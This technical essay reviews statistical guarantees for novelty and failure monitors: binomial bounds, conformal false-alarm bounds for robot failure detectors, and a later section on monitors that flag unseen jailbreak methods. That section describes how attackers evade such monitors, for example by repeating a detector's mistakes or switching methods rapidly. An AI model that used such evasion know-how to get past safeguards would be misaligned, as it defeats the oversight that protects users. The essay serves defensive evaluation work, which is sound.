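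Suppose the two trials give one success and one failure. The prediction set is "success", and an engineer might conclude with 64% confidence that the failure probability is at most 80%, when it is actually 90%. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem describes how often the prediction set covers the next outcome and does not estimate b. They recommend standard statistical methods for estimating a proportion from repeated trials.

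### The binomial bound

Clopper and Pearson published the best-known of these methods in 1934. Suppose a controller fails in k of n independent trials. The upper bound on its failure probability, at confidence 1 − δ, is the largest q for which k or fewer failures have probability at least δ.

Vincent and colleagues give a short proof that the bound falls below the true failure probability with probability less than δ. Whatever the true value is, this happens only if the number of observed failures is at or below some threshold, and the probability of seeing so few failures is less than δ.

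When no trial fails, the calculation is simple. A controller with failure probability q gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − q)^n, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence, 59 trials without a failure support the claim "below 5%", and 299 support "below 1%". Each observed failure raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures observed | Trials needed for "below 5%" | Trials needed for "below 1%" |
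|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The number 59 also appeared in the calibration-conditional guarantee, because the number of calibration scores in the top 5% of normal scores is a binomial count. This connection weakens part of Coppola and Mazo's argument. In their example, with one failure in two trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 64% confidence is the value of q for which 1 − q² = 0.36, or 80%, which is the conclusion they reject. If b is 90%, that bound is wrong, but a bound with 64% confidence may be wrong for up to 36% of draws, and this one is wrong for 19%. If an engineer fixes E and the level in advance, and certifies the controller only when the prediction set excludes failure, a controller with b above E will pass with probability less than 1 − E². Repeating this test for every E gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. The theorem can therefore support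 a bound on b, but only with this extra step.

Coppola and Mazo's other objection is sound. Lin and Bansal set the conformal level at (k + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of simulations and k is the number of collisions they have already counted, but the theorem requires a level fixed beforehand. Its guarantee depends on the prediction set widening to include failure when the calibration trials go badly, and adjusting the level to the count prevents that. Lin and Bansal also state that the safe fraction of the region is "distributed according to the Beta distribution". That fraction is a fixed, unknown number, so giving it a probability distribution requires a prior belief about it, as in Bayesian statistics. Their proof contains no such prior.

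Their conformal proof is faulty, but their final formula is correct. It gives an error rate at which k or fewer collisions in N simulations would have probability at most β, where 1 − β is the confidence. The smallest such rate is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 731 collisions in 3,684,118 simulations, it gives the same 99.979%, so an engineer who relied on that number would not have been misled.

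The dispute does not affect Vincent and colleagues' failure bound, which they prove directly from the binomial distribution. They mention conformal prediction only in a remark after the proof, where they observe that it reduces to Clopper–Pearson for pass-or-fail data. Coppola and Mazo write that they have disproved this claim, but it is correct if it refers to testing every possible failure rate in the way just described.

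The calibration-conditional guarantee has a more direct use in the same field. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) starts with an estimate of the states a system can reach, adjusts that region using calibration data, and bounds the probability that a new sample falls outside it. The adjusted region is both the prediction set and what the engineer wants to certify, so the theorem applies directly.

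### Conditions on the trials

The binomial bound is also distribution-free, but one of its conditions is that the developer must fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose a developer runs 59 trials, sees one failure, and runs 34 more to try to meet the 93-trial requirement. A controller that fails exactly 5% of the time then has about a 7.5% chance of passing at either stage, instead of the permitted 5%.

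The developer must also choose the controller before the trials or correct for choosing it afterward. If someone tests 20 controllers and reports the one with the lowest bound, that bound is more likely than the others to be too low by luck. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by computing each bound at a higher confidence level. For the selected controller's bound to have 95% confidence, each of the 20 bounds needs about 99.74%. A claim of "below 5%" then takes 117 failure-free trials of each controller instead of 59.

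If the trials are simulations, the bound applies to the simulator. Vincent and colleagues first assume that the simulator matches reality exactly, acknowledge that it never does, and then show how to allow for a known amount of error. If the real failure probability could be up to two percentage points higher than the simulated one, a bound of 1% becomes 3%. The simulated trials cannot show how large that difference is.

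Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of situation, even when their overall probability is low. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), which still lists Lin and Bansal's work among methods with probabilistic safety guarantees, warns that a conformal set may cover most sampled endpoints but miss a rare group of states separate from the rest. In the car example, the unsafe 0.02% of starting states could all belong to one recognizable traffic situation. A fleet that met this situation every day would have far more collisions than the certified rate, because the 99.979% figure holds only for starting states sampled the way Lin and Bansal sampled them.

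The inputs used to test a novelty monitor determine which type of error the bound covers. If 59 fresh normal inputs set off no alarm, the developer can claim a false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. To make a claim about misses, the developer needs trials on inputs that the monitor should catch.

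## Robot failure monitors: a false-alarm bound read as a miss bound

Robots can learn tasks such as folding a towel by imitating human demonstrations. The learned controller, called a policy, fails in some runs, for instance by dropping the object or missing the target, and an operator wants an alarm early enough to step in. Failed runs are hard to collect and vary widely, so many researchers calibrate the alarm only on successful runs. A normal input is then a whole successful run, and the alternative is the distribution of failed runs, of which the calibration set contains no examples.

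FAIL-Detect, from the Toyota Research Institute, is a monitor of this kind. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical bound on its false alarms and shows in experiments that it can catch failures without being trained on any. A reader may wrongly conclude that the bound also limits missed failures.

### How FAIL-Detect sets its alarm

The first stage computes a score at each time step. Xu and colleagues compared several and did best with one they call logpZO. They train a neural network on observations from successful demonstrations, where an observation O combines features of the camera images with the robot's own state. The network learns to move observations toward random noise. For each O and each noise sample Z from a standard Gaussian distribution, it learns the direction Z − O along the straight line between them. Given a new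 observation, the network f takes a single step, and the score is the squared length of the result:

score(O) = ‖O + f(O, 0)‖²

A familiar observation should land about as far from the origin as Gaussian noise does. An unfamiliar one tends to land farther out, so it gets a higher score.

The second stage sets a threshold that changes during a run, because even a successful run has easy and difficult moments. The engineer runs the policy on the task, keeps the successful runs and splits them into two groups. The engineer uses the first group to compute the average score μ(t) at each time step t and a scale s(t), which can be larger at steps where successful runs vary more. For each run in the second group, the engineer finds the maximum of (score − μ(t))/s(t) over all steps. The 95th percentile of these maxima is h, and the alarm sounds as soon as a new run's score exceeds μ(t) + h·s(t).

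Each run in the second group contributes one number, so the ranking argument for conformal p-values applies to whole runs, not individual time steps. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the runs in that group, the probability that it sets off an alarm at any point during the run is at most α, here 5%.

Strictly, this requires the small-sample correction that the "1 +" provides in a conformal p-value. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, use the same kind of threshold with an ordinary percentile, so they call their error level approximate. Xu and colleagues also describe an ordinary percentile. In simulation, where they usually had hundreds of successful runs, the difference is tiny. On physical robots it can matter, because in one setting they computed h from only 10 runs. A new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of peaking above all 10, so the false-alarm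 probability was at least 9%.

### What FAIL-Detect caught

Xu and colleagues tested the monitor on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms, and on two physical ones, folding a red towel and wiping up a spill. They also changed the conditions. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the run. In the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, and in the spill task, they swapped the usual cleaning towel for a green one.

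The FAIL-Detect paper compares its method with two existing monitors, STAC and PCA-kmeans. STAC samples 256 possible action plans at each step and raises an alarm when successive plans differ too much. PCA-kmeans measures how far an observation lies from clusters of training observations. Across 16 comparisons of accuracy in simulation, FAIL-Detect's logpZO score ranked in the top three 11 times, STAC nine times and PCA-kmeans three times. STAC usually raised an alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

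The main result, averaging the best score from each setting, is a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that pass without an alarm. A score of 76% could therefore come from 57% detection with 5% false alarms, or from 82% detection with 30% false alarms. Xu and colleagues show the two rates separately only in charts.

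*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduces a rival monitor called FIPER, gives separate figures for logpZO on five other tasks. Calibration used 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per physical task, and the results are averages over nominal false-alarm levels from 1% to 10%.

| Task | Failures detected | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 57% | 23% |
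| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 48% | 10% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 17% | 7% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 54% | 24% |
| Pushing a chair | 100% | 17% |
| Average | 55% | 16% |

The retest differed from Xu and colleagues' original FAIL-Detect in combining scores over 15 steps and using a constant threshold. Each physical task had only 20 test runs. Even so, the same score, calibrated in the same way, had a miss rate of 0% on one task and 83% on another.

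The false-alarm rates exceed the nominal levels partly because many test runs took place under altered conditions, which the bound doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues had the same problem on their physical robot when they calibrated only under familiar conditions and tested under new ones. Some monitors flagged nearly every successful run, though the researchers suggest that many of these runs were slow or jittery enough to deserve an alarm.

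FAIL-Detect treats failure as a kind of novelty because the demonstrations contain only successes. But a robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a towel is crumpled, and can fail in familiar ones, such as by dropping a flat towel. In the FIPER experiments, the policies failed in 11%, 40% and 60% of runs on the three simulated tasks under familiar conditions. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, warn that for modern general-purpose policies, a shift in what the robot observes does not by itself reliably predict failure.

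### Which errors the "statistical guarantees" cover

Xu and colleagues correctly write in their introduction that the threshold comes "with statistical guarantees on false positive rates", and in the method section they define a false positive as a success marked as a failure. They are less precise in the conclusion, where they write that the method can "accurately and efficiently identify failures while providing statistical guarantees" and that they have shown unseen failures can be detected effectively. The claim about unseen failures rests on experiments and the guarantees rest on a theorem about successes, but the passage doesn't separate them. They also promise "statistical guarantees" on their project page without saying which error these limit.

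The method is not mistaken, and its derivation states the guarantee correctly. But someone who reads only the abstract and conclusion, as a busy safety assessor might, could take the 5% to be the share of failures that the monitor misses.

Other papers on similar monitors are harder to misread this way. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states STAC's guarantee as a limit on the probability of a false alarm during a new successful run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also name false alarms explicitly. The FIPER paper states most plainly that its bound concerns the monitor's ability "to recognize successes as such, not failures", and that a result about failures would require failure data.

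### Meeting the bound without detecting failures

Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm at random with probability 5% in each run, regardless of what the robot does. Its false-alarm rate is 5% for any robot, task or data distribution, so it satisfies the guarantee, but it misses 95% of failed runs.

In the FIPER experiments, STAC flagged 9% of the failed runs on the block-sorting task and 14% of the successful ones, so its alarms were weak evidence that a run was going well. The likely reason is that the robot had several good ways to sort the blocks, and its plans changed abruptly when it settled on one.

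As noted earlier, a monitor with too few calibration examples for its error level can never raise an alarm. An engineer could cause this by lowering the error level to make the system safer. With 19 successful calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, so the monitor can raise an alarm at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01. At the lower level, its false-alarm rate is zero and its miss rate is 100%. An alarm at α = 0.01 requires at least 99 calibration runs.

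Even when the alarm can sound, a small calibration set can make it miss many failures. With 19 or 20 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the highest peak score among them, so one clumsy but successful run can raise it above the scores of many failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that in tests on physical robots with 20 calibration runs, outliers among the successes lowered the detection rates of some methods. The false-alarm bound still holds, because a higher threshold can only reduce false alarms.

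The chosen level, α, also doesn't show how sensitive a monitor is. One of the two scores that Rolland and colleagues tested became competitive only when they set α between 0.85 and 0.99. At 0.99 the theorem allows an alarm in almost every successful run, although the monitors flagged only 10–15% of normal time steps.

### How much detection is possible

A general limit prevents any choice of score from fixing this. Let P be the distribution of normal inputs and Q the distribution of novel ones. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

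Take any fixed rule and let A be the set of inputs that set off its alarm. The false-alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). Then

Q(A) = P(A) + [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ α + TV.

The first term is at most α by assumption, and the difference in brackets is at most TV by definition. If the rule uses a random number or a randomly drawn calibration set, then Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV holds for every outcome of the draw, and averaging over the outcomes gives the same limit.

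The miss rate is therefore at least 1 − α − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. With α = 5% and TV = 0.3, every monitor misses at least 65% of novel inputs. A distribution-free guarantee makes no assumption about Q, so Q can be arbitrarily close to P, and TV arbitrarily close to zero. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore cannot guarantee a miss rate below 95% for every possible Q. A better guarantee requires information about Q, either from labelled examples of danger or from restrictions on what novel inputs can look like. Learnability theorems deal with such restrictions.

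The limit is only an upper bound on the detection rate, so a large total variation distance allows good detection but doesn't guarantee it. The score may respond to the wrong thing. Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the alarm sounds above 1.645, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the scores of novel inputs follow the same distribution shifted by d, the detection rate is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1.645 − d. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 2Φ(|d|/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

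| Shift in mean score | Detection rate | Miss rate | Upper limit on detection, α + TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 26% | 74% | 43% |
| +2 | 64% | 36% | 73% |
| +3 | 91% | 9% | 92% |
| −1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 43% |

All four rows have the same 5% false-alarm guarantee. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best possible test between two known distributions, shows that for the positive shifts no other rule using this score could detect more failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. To detect more failures at a shift of 1, an engineer must use a better score or accept more false alarms.

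In the last row, novel inputs look more typical than normal ones, and the monitor catches fewer of them than a random alarm would. The distance is the same as for a shift of +1, and an alarm that sounded on unusually low scores would catch 26%. But someone calibrating only on normal inputs couldn't know whether to sound the alarm on high or low scores. A robot's frozen camera could produce a case like this, because each repeated frame is an ordinary picture.

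### Twenty kinds of failure in a surgical robot

A developer can measure detection by making a robot fail and counting the alarms. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on two simulated tasks and two tasks that a physical research version of the da Vinci surgical robot performed on synthetic tissue. The monitor uses a network that has learned how the camera view normally changes over a few steps, given the robot's commands. It scores how poorly the view that follows fits what the network has learned, using a calculation similar to logpZO.

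For each task, Huang and colleagues calibrated on 19 successful runs at α = 0.05, so the threshold was the highest of the 19 peak scores. They set separate thresholds for a fixed camera overlooking the workspace and a camera on the robot's wrist, then tested both on 80 new successes and 320 failures. The policies produced 90 of the failures on their own, and the researchers induced the other 230, for example by opening the gripper or adding an extra needle to the scene. A detection counted only if the score was above the threshold after the failure had begun.

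| Task | Failure | Fixed camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup | Needle dropped | 12/20 | 20/20 |
| | Insecure grasp | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| | Blood obscuring the view | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| | Unfamiliar starting position | 3/20 | 20/20 |
| | Motion differs from the command | 2/20 | 20/20 |
| | Needle slips | 15/20 | 20/20 |
| Ring over post | Ring misaligned with post | 0/20 | 13/20 |
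| | Insecure grasp | 0/20 | 20/20 |
| | Ring dropped | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| | Blood obscuring the view | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| | Sideways drift | 1/20 | 20/20 |
| | Ring slips | 12/20 | 20/20 |
| Tissue retraction | Grasp lost | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| | Tissue held in place | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| | Tissue disturbed | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| | Stray needle in view | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Shunt insertion | Shunt misaligned | 6/10 | 8/10 |
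| | Shunt disturbed | 5/10 | 10/10 |
| | Sideways drift | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| | Camera frozen | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| **All failures** | | **148/320 (46%)** | **306/320 (96%)** |
| **False alarms** | | **0/80** | **2/80** |

Both cameras had the same guarantee, and the one with the cleaner false-alarm record missed more than half of the failures. An assessor who saw only the bottom row would choose the fixed camera. (Huang and colleagues abbreviate their failure detection rate as FDR, which elsewhere usually stands for false discovery rate.)

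Camera position is only part of the explanation. With the fixed camera, the main score caught none of the 20 insecure needle grasps, while a version that ignored the robot's commands caught 14 and raised one false alarm in 20 successes. The fixed camera's images therefore contained evidence of failure that the main score missed. With the wrist camera, the main score caught 96% of failures and an adaptation of logpZO caught 62%, both at a 2.5% false-alarm rate. A score based on the network's uncertainty about the coming view caught 13 of the 320 failures with the wrist camera and 5 with the fixed one, fewer than the 16 that the random monitor would be expected to catch.

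When Huang and colleagues replaced their constant threshold with a time-varying one modeled on FAIL-Detect's, the wrist camera's false alarms fell from two to none, but its detection rate also fell, from 96% to 88%.

The 96% detection rate is strong evidence that a monitor calibrated only on successes can work well. Huang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 92.8% to 97.4%, with the thresholds held fixed. But the rate is an average over a mixture of failures that they chose. The monitor detected 99% of the induced failures and 88% of those that the policies produced on their own, and the lowest rate in the wrist column was 65%, for the misaligned ring. A hospital where most failures were misalignments would see a much higher miss rate from the same monitor, and Huang and colleagues did not measure detection for kinds of failure outside their twenty.

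### The case for bounding false alarms

The false-alarm bound is still useful, because an alarm helps only if someone responds to it. Hennhöfer and colleagues argue that frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system. They don't measure how operators behave, but the arithmetic makes the concern plausible.

The FIPER paper compares thresholds that have a false-alarm guarantee with one that doesn't. The threshold without the guarantee takes a percentile separately at each time step, so the chances of a false alarm accumulate over a run. With this threshold, FIPER detected 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. With a constant threshold that has the guarantee, it detected 59% of failures and flagged 13% of successes. The paper's headline results use the threshold without the guarantee, so the false-alarm theorem doesn't apply to them.

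Suppose a robot succeeds in 980 of 1,000 runs, about the success rate of Xu and colleagues' policy for moving a can in familiar conditions. At FIPER's measured rates, the unguaranteed threshold would catch about 18 of the 20 failures and raise 343 false alarms. The guaranteed threshold would catch about 12 and raise 127 false alarms. If the extra false alarms led the operator to ignore a third of all warnings, the operator would act on only 12 of the 18 detections, about as many as the guaranteed threshold catches.

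The problem also affects AI agents that carry out software tasks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, only a quarter of alerts are genuine if 5% of runs fail, and only 6% if 1% of runs fail.

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much trouble they cause. The FIPER paper contrasts a warehouse, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous but a person must check every warning, with surgical assistance, where an early warning may be worth many false ones. A conformal threshold lets the operator set the accepted false-alarm rate before deployment, without first collecting examples of failures.

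Collecting suitable failures is difficult. Xu and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on known failures may not recognize new ones, and Römer and colleagues note that producing failures on physical robots can be unsafe and expensive. Good policies also rarely fail. One of Xu and colleagues' towel-folding policies failed in only 2 of 50 runs under familiar conditions. By the binomial bound, to claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 failed runs, all of them detected. At a failure rate of 4%, that takes about 1,475 runs, whereas 19 successful runs are enough to set an alarm with a 5% false-alarm bound. Inducing failures, as Huang and colleagues did, is much quicker, but the resulting miss bound applies only to the induced failures.

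## Detecting new kinds of jailbreak: few false alarms, many misses

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give a harmful response that its safeguards would normally prevent. Failed robot runs are scarce, but researchers have published many jailbreak methods, with plenty of examples of each. But new methods keep appearing, and a defense calibrated on the old ones may not recognize them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that check a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm when no known method seems to explain them.

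The reference data here are attacks. A "normal" input is a prompt from a known attack method, so it may well be dangerous, and a "novel" input is a prompt from some other method. An alarm suggests that the developer's list of attack methods is out of date, not that the prompt is harmful. Ordinary questions don't come from a known attack method either, and Qian and colleagues did not test the monitors on them, so the monitors' reported false-alarm rates don't apply to ordinary users.

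### One p-value for each known method

Before the model answers a prompt, the monitor reads the model's internal activations and compresses them to at most 32 numbers. For each known method k, the score is the distance between these numbers and that method's average, adjusted for how much the method's prompts vary. Each method has its own calibration set, so each new prompt x gets one conformal p-value per method, p_k(x). A small p_k(x) is evidence that x did not come from method k.

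Since a single small p-value can occur by chance, the main monitor, Persist-3, averages −log p_k over the last 10 prompts for each known method k. This average is usually close to 1 if the prompts come from method k, and higher if they look unusual for it. Persist-3 raises an alarm when the smallest of these averages stays at or above a threshold τ for three prompts in a row, so an alarm requires evidence against every known method. If evidence against any one method were enough, the alarm would sound constantly, because prompts from one known method often look nothing like those from another.

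Persist-3 bases each decision on only the last 12 prompts. Qian and colleagues compared it with SR-DKW, which keeps a running total R from the start of the stream. For each prompt, SR-DKW raises the p-values slightly to allow for error in the calibration sets, takes the largest, p, and updates the total:

new R = (1 + old R) × (1 + λ(1 − 2p)), with λ between 0 and 1.

A p below 1/2 makes the second factor greater than 1, so weak evidence can build up over hundreds of prompts.

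The researchers set the thresholds using known methods only. For each monitor, they chose the most sensitive threshold that raised an alarm on at most 1% of validation streams from a single known method, and on at most 5% of those that switched from one known method to another.

### Eleven methods, each held out in turn

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods, two standard collections of harmful requests and four openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They held out each method in turn, calibrated the monitor on the others, and tested whether it detected when a stream switched to the held-out method. Repeating this with five random data splits gave 330 completed configurations. In the main test, each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched after the first 500.

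| Monitor | False alarms on streams from one known method | Switches to an unseen method detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 0 of 1,835 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| SR-DKW, full history | 0 of 1,835 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| SR-DKW without the calibration correction | 8 of 1,835 | 72.0% | 28.0% |

Neither Persist-3 nor SR-DKW raised a false alarm, but one missed more than half of the switches and the other missed more than a third. Every stream contained 500 prompts from the unseen method, so the misses were not due to a shortage of evidence.

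On a second random split of the same data, tested on shorter streams, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 and had a detection rate of 41.4%. Qian and colleagues designed the first split after seeing some earlier detection results, and they describe its evaluation as exploratory. They fixed the protocol for the second split before computing its detection results.

### Two theorems with different conditions

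The paper proves one theorem about false alarms and another about detection. For Persist-3's settings, the false-alarm theorem states that

probability of an alarm ≤ exp(−21.95 (τ − μ)² / b²).

Here μ is the average of −log p_k for prompts that come from method k, and b = log(n + 1) is the largest value −log p_k can take with n calibration prompts. The theorem applies to one decision, and requires that the last 12 prompts all come from the same known method and that τ is greater than μ.

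The detection theorem concerns prompts from an unseen method. Let Δ_k be the average of −log p_k for those prompts, minus τ. If Δ_k is positive for every known method k, then once 12 prompts from the unseen method have arrived,

probability of an alarm ≥ 1 − 3 × the sum over all k of exp(−20 Δ_k² / b_k²).

The second theorem also requires the new method to be separated from every known one by more than the threshold. A developer can estimate μ from known attacks, but Δ_k depends on prompts that nobody has seen yet. If the new method resembles even one known method closely enough to make that Δ_k negative, the guarantee does not apply. A longer window at the same threshold would then make a miss more likely, because the average would fall below τ more reliably.

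The smallest separation has the most influence on the bound. With seven known methods, 99 calibration prompts for each, and the threshold of 2.556 from the main test, a 95% detection guarantee requires a window of 65 prompts if every Δ_k is 1, and 257 if every Δ_k is 0.5.

Qian and colleagues write in their abstract that the detection probability "approaches one exponentially fast as the window grows", and in the same sentence they limit this claim to sources well separated from all known ones. After the theorem, they state that an unseen source does not necessarily meet this condition. Their account is accurate, but someone who remembers only the first half of the sentence in the abstract could take it as a promise to catch any new kind of jailbreak.

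### Separation and detection

To check the role of separation, Qian and colleagues estimated the smallest Δ_k for each of the eleven held-out methods and compared it with the share of switches that Persist-3 detected. The correlation was 0.98, and almost the same in the second split.

This is good evidence that resemblance to a known method explains the misses. It is a weaker test of the theorem, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, because they computed the separation from the same kind of p-values that trigger the alarm. It also can't be used for forecasting, since estimating a new method's separation requires prompts from that method.

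They also prove an identifiability limit. If an unseen method produces p-values with the same joint distribution as those of a known method, no monitor that relies on these p-values can tell the two apart, however long it runs. This is the general limit on detection, applied to the case where the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero. The distributions can match even when the prompts differ, because the monitor keeps at most 32 numbers per prompt and discards the rest.

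### What the false-alarm theorem leaves open

The zero false alarms were measured, and the theorem alone would not have predicted them. With 99 calibration prompts and τ = 2.556, μ should be about 0.97, so the bound on a false alarm at any one decision is about 7%. A stream of 1,000 prompts involves nearly 1,000 decisions, and their bounds add up to far more than 100%.

Qian and colleagues give two reasons why the theory does not guarantee an alarm rate. First, they chose τ by counting alarms on validation streams, which does not ensure any preset rate on future streams. Second, a conformal p-value is guaranteed to be valid for one new prompt, not for a whole stream judged against the same calibration sets.

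False-alarm rates also depend on the length of the stream. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and lengthened the streams from 40 prompts to 1,000. Persist-3's false-alarm rate rose from 0.05% to 1%, and SR-DKW's rose from zero to 14.8%. SR-DKW's lack of false alarms in the main test therefore depended on a threshold set for 40-prompt streams.

Streams that mix known methods can also cause false alarms, because no single method explains the whole window. One switch between known methods set off Persist-3 in only 0.6% of the long streams, but switching every five prompts set it off in 61% of streams. The theorem does not cover switching this frequent, because the last 12 prompts never all come from one method.

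### Added protection for existing guardrails

A monitor that misses half of all new methods can still be useful if it catches attacks that would otherwise succeed. Qian and colleagues tested this with MTK and Prompt Guard 2, two guardrails that judge prompts one at a time. They replayed recorded streams that switched from a known method to an unseen one, using attacks on a Llama model. The streams contained 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded. Once the monitor raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt, for example to a stricter review.

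| Guardrail | Successful attacks blocked alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points required escalating an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts in those streams. On streams that switched only between known methods, the share of prompts needing intervention rose by less than two points.

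Between five and eight of every 100 extra escalations stopped an attack that had originally succeeded. Such attacks made up about 6% of all prompts in the streams, so the monitor was not especially good at identifying them. Qian and colleagues point out that adding any trigger to a guardrail can only increase the number of blocked attacks. They did not compare their trigger with another tuned to the same alarm rate. They also counted every escalated attack as stopped and did not simulate attackers who change their behavior after an escalation.

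### From held-out methods to future ones

Holding out a whole method is a stricter test than holding out random prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets to train classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On random splits, a classifier gave a malicious prompt a higher score than a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the figure fell to 91.2%, partly because a classifier can learn to recognize a dataset's formatting instead of the attack.

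The result still depends on what remains in the pool. For two collections of direct harmful requests, Fomin's classifier was 71.1% accurate when only the tested collection was held out, and 44.6% when both were. For two jailbreak collections, holding out both instead of one made almost no difference. By contrast, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that a detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from held-out families, with no false alarms. That test had only four families, all aimed at extracting a model's hidden instructions, and the figure does not show how many attacks the detector would catch from a fifth family that worked differently.

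Qian and colleagues' monitors look for new methods, so they are more likely to miss a new attack that resembles an old one. The same resemblance helps a classifier that recognizes attacks. The monitors' 45.8% detection rate therefore depends on how much the eleven chosen methods resemble one another. The rate could be much lower if most future methods are variations on known ones, or higher if most are radically new.

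Held-out results do support a guarantee about the next kind of jailbreak if the kinds are exchangeable. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves distribution-free coverage for a new environment, such as a new measuring electrode, using data from several earlier ones, provided that the environments themselves are exchangeable. The same ranking argument works for attack methods. Suppose a developer builds a monitor and then measures its detection rate on ten methods that played no part in building it. If those ten and the next method to appear are exchangeable, the chance that the next one has a lower detection rate than all ten is at most 1/11. To lower that bound to 5%, the developer needs 19 such methods, however many prompts each one supplies.

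Exchangeability is hard to defend here, because people who invent new methods know about the old ones and often set out to do something different. Testing a detector on data collected after its training data avoids treating an old method as new. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023 and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, retraining every week on the detector's own labels kept the miss rate at 0.3%, compared with 4% without retraining. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design prompts to evade it.

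### When the attacker chooses the alternative

An attacker who can observe a monitor's responses has no reason to draw prompts from a fixed distribution. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an attacker who finds one mistake in a fixed classifier can repeat that example indefinitely. A detector that misses one prompt in 10,000 on a test set would then miss every prompt the attacker sends. The average miss rate on the test set gives no protection because the attacker chooses the prompts.

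Goldwasser and colleagues show that a guarantee is still possible with stronger assumptions. The system must be allowed to refuse some inputs, and it must see a batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to refuse. The correct labels must also follow the same rule in training and in use, and that rule must come from a known class with a limited Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Their algorithm trains a classifier, then searches for alternative rules that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs, and refuses those inputs. This search can expose a large cluster of repeated mistakes. With enough data, the algorithm makes few errors on the inputs it accepts and refuses few normal ones, even if the attacker knows the classifier. However, a service that must answer each prompt immediately cannot wait for a batch, and nobody has established that harmfulness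 follows a rule of this kind.

Qian and colleagues exclude an attacker who watches the monitor and adapts to it, but they tested rapid switching. When blocks of three prompts from an unseen method alternated with blocks of three from known methods, Persist-3 raised an alarm in only 8% of the unseen blocks, compared with 45% for blocks of 12. It still caught at least one unseen block in 61% of the streams. The switching followed a fixed schedule, so these results don't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

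A more direct test lets the attacker try again after the defense is in place. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) ran this test on a guard for AI agents by repeating an automated search for attacks against the finished guard. The guard reduced the success rate in all six categories of attack, from 43.3% to 8.3% in one but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in another. These figures apply to that search procedure and its budget of three rounds of refinement.

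When attackers keep searching, the effort they need to find a successful jailbreak can be more informative than a miss rate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute says that by December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested, although finding them was taking experts longer for some models. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold, and that two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000. A cheaper method that FAR.AI did not try would lower that figure.

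## Signal classifiers on new groups: exchangeability assumed at deployment

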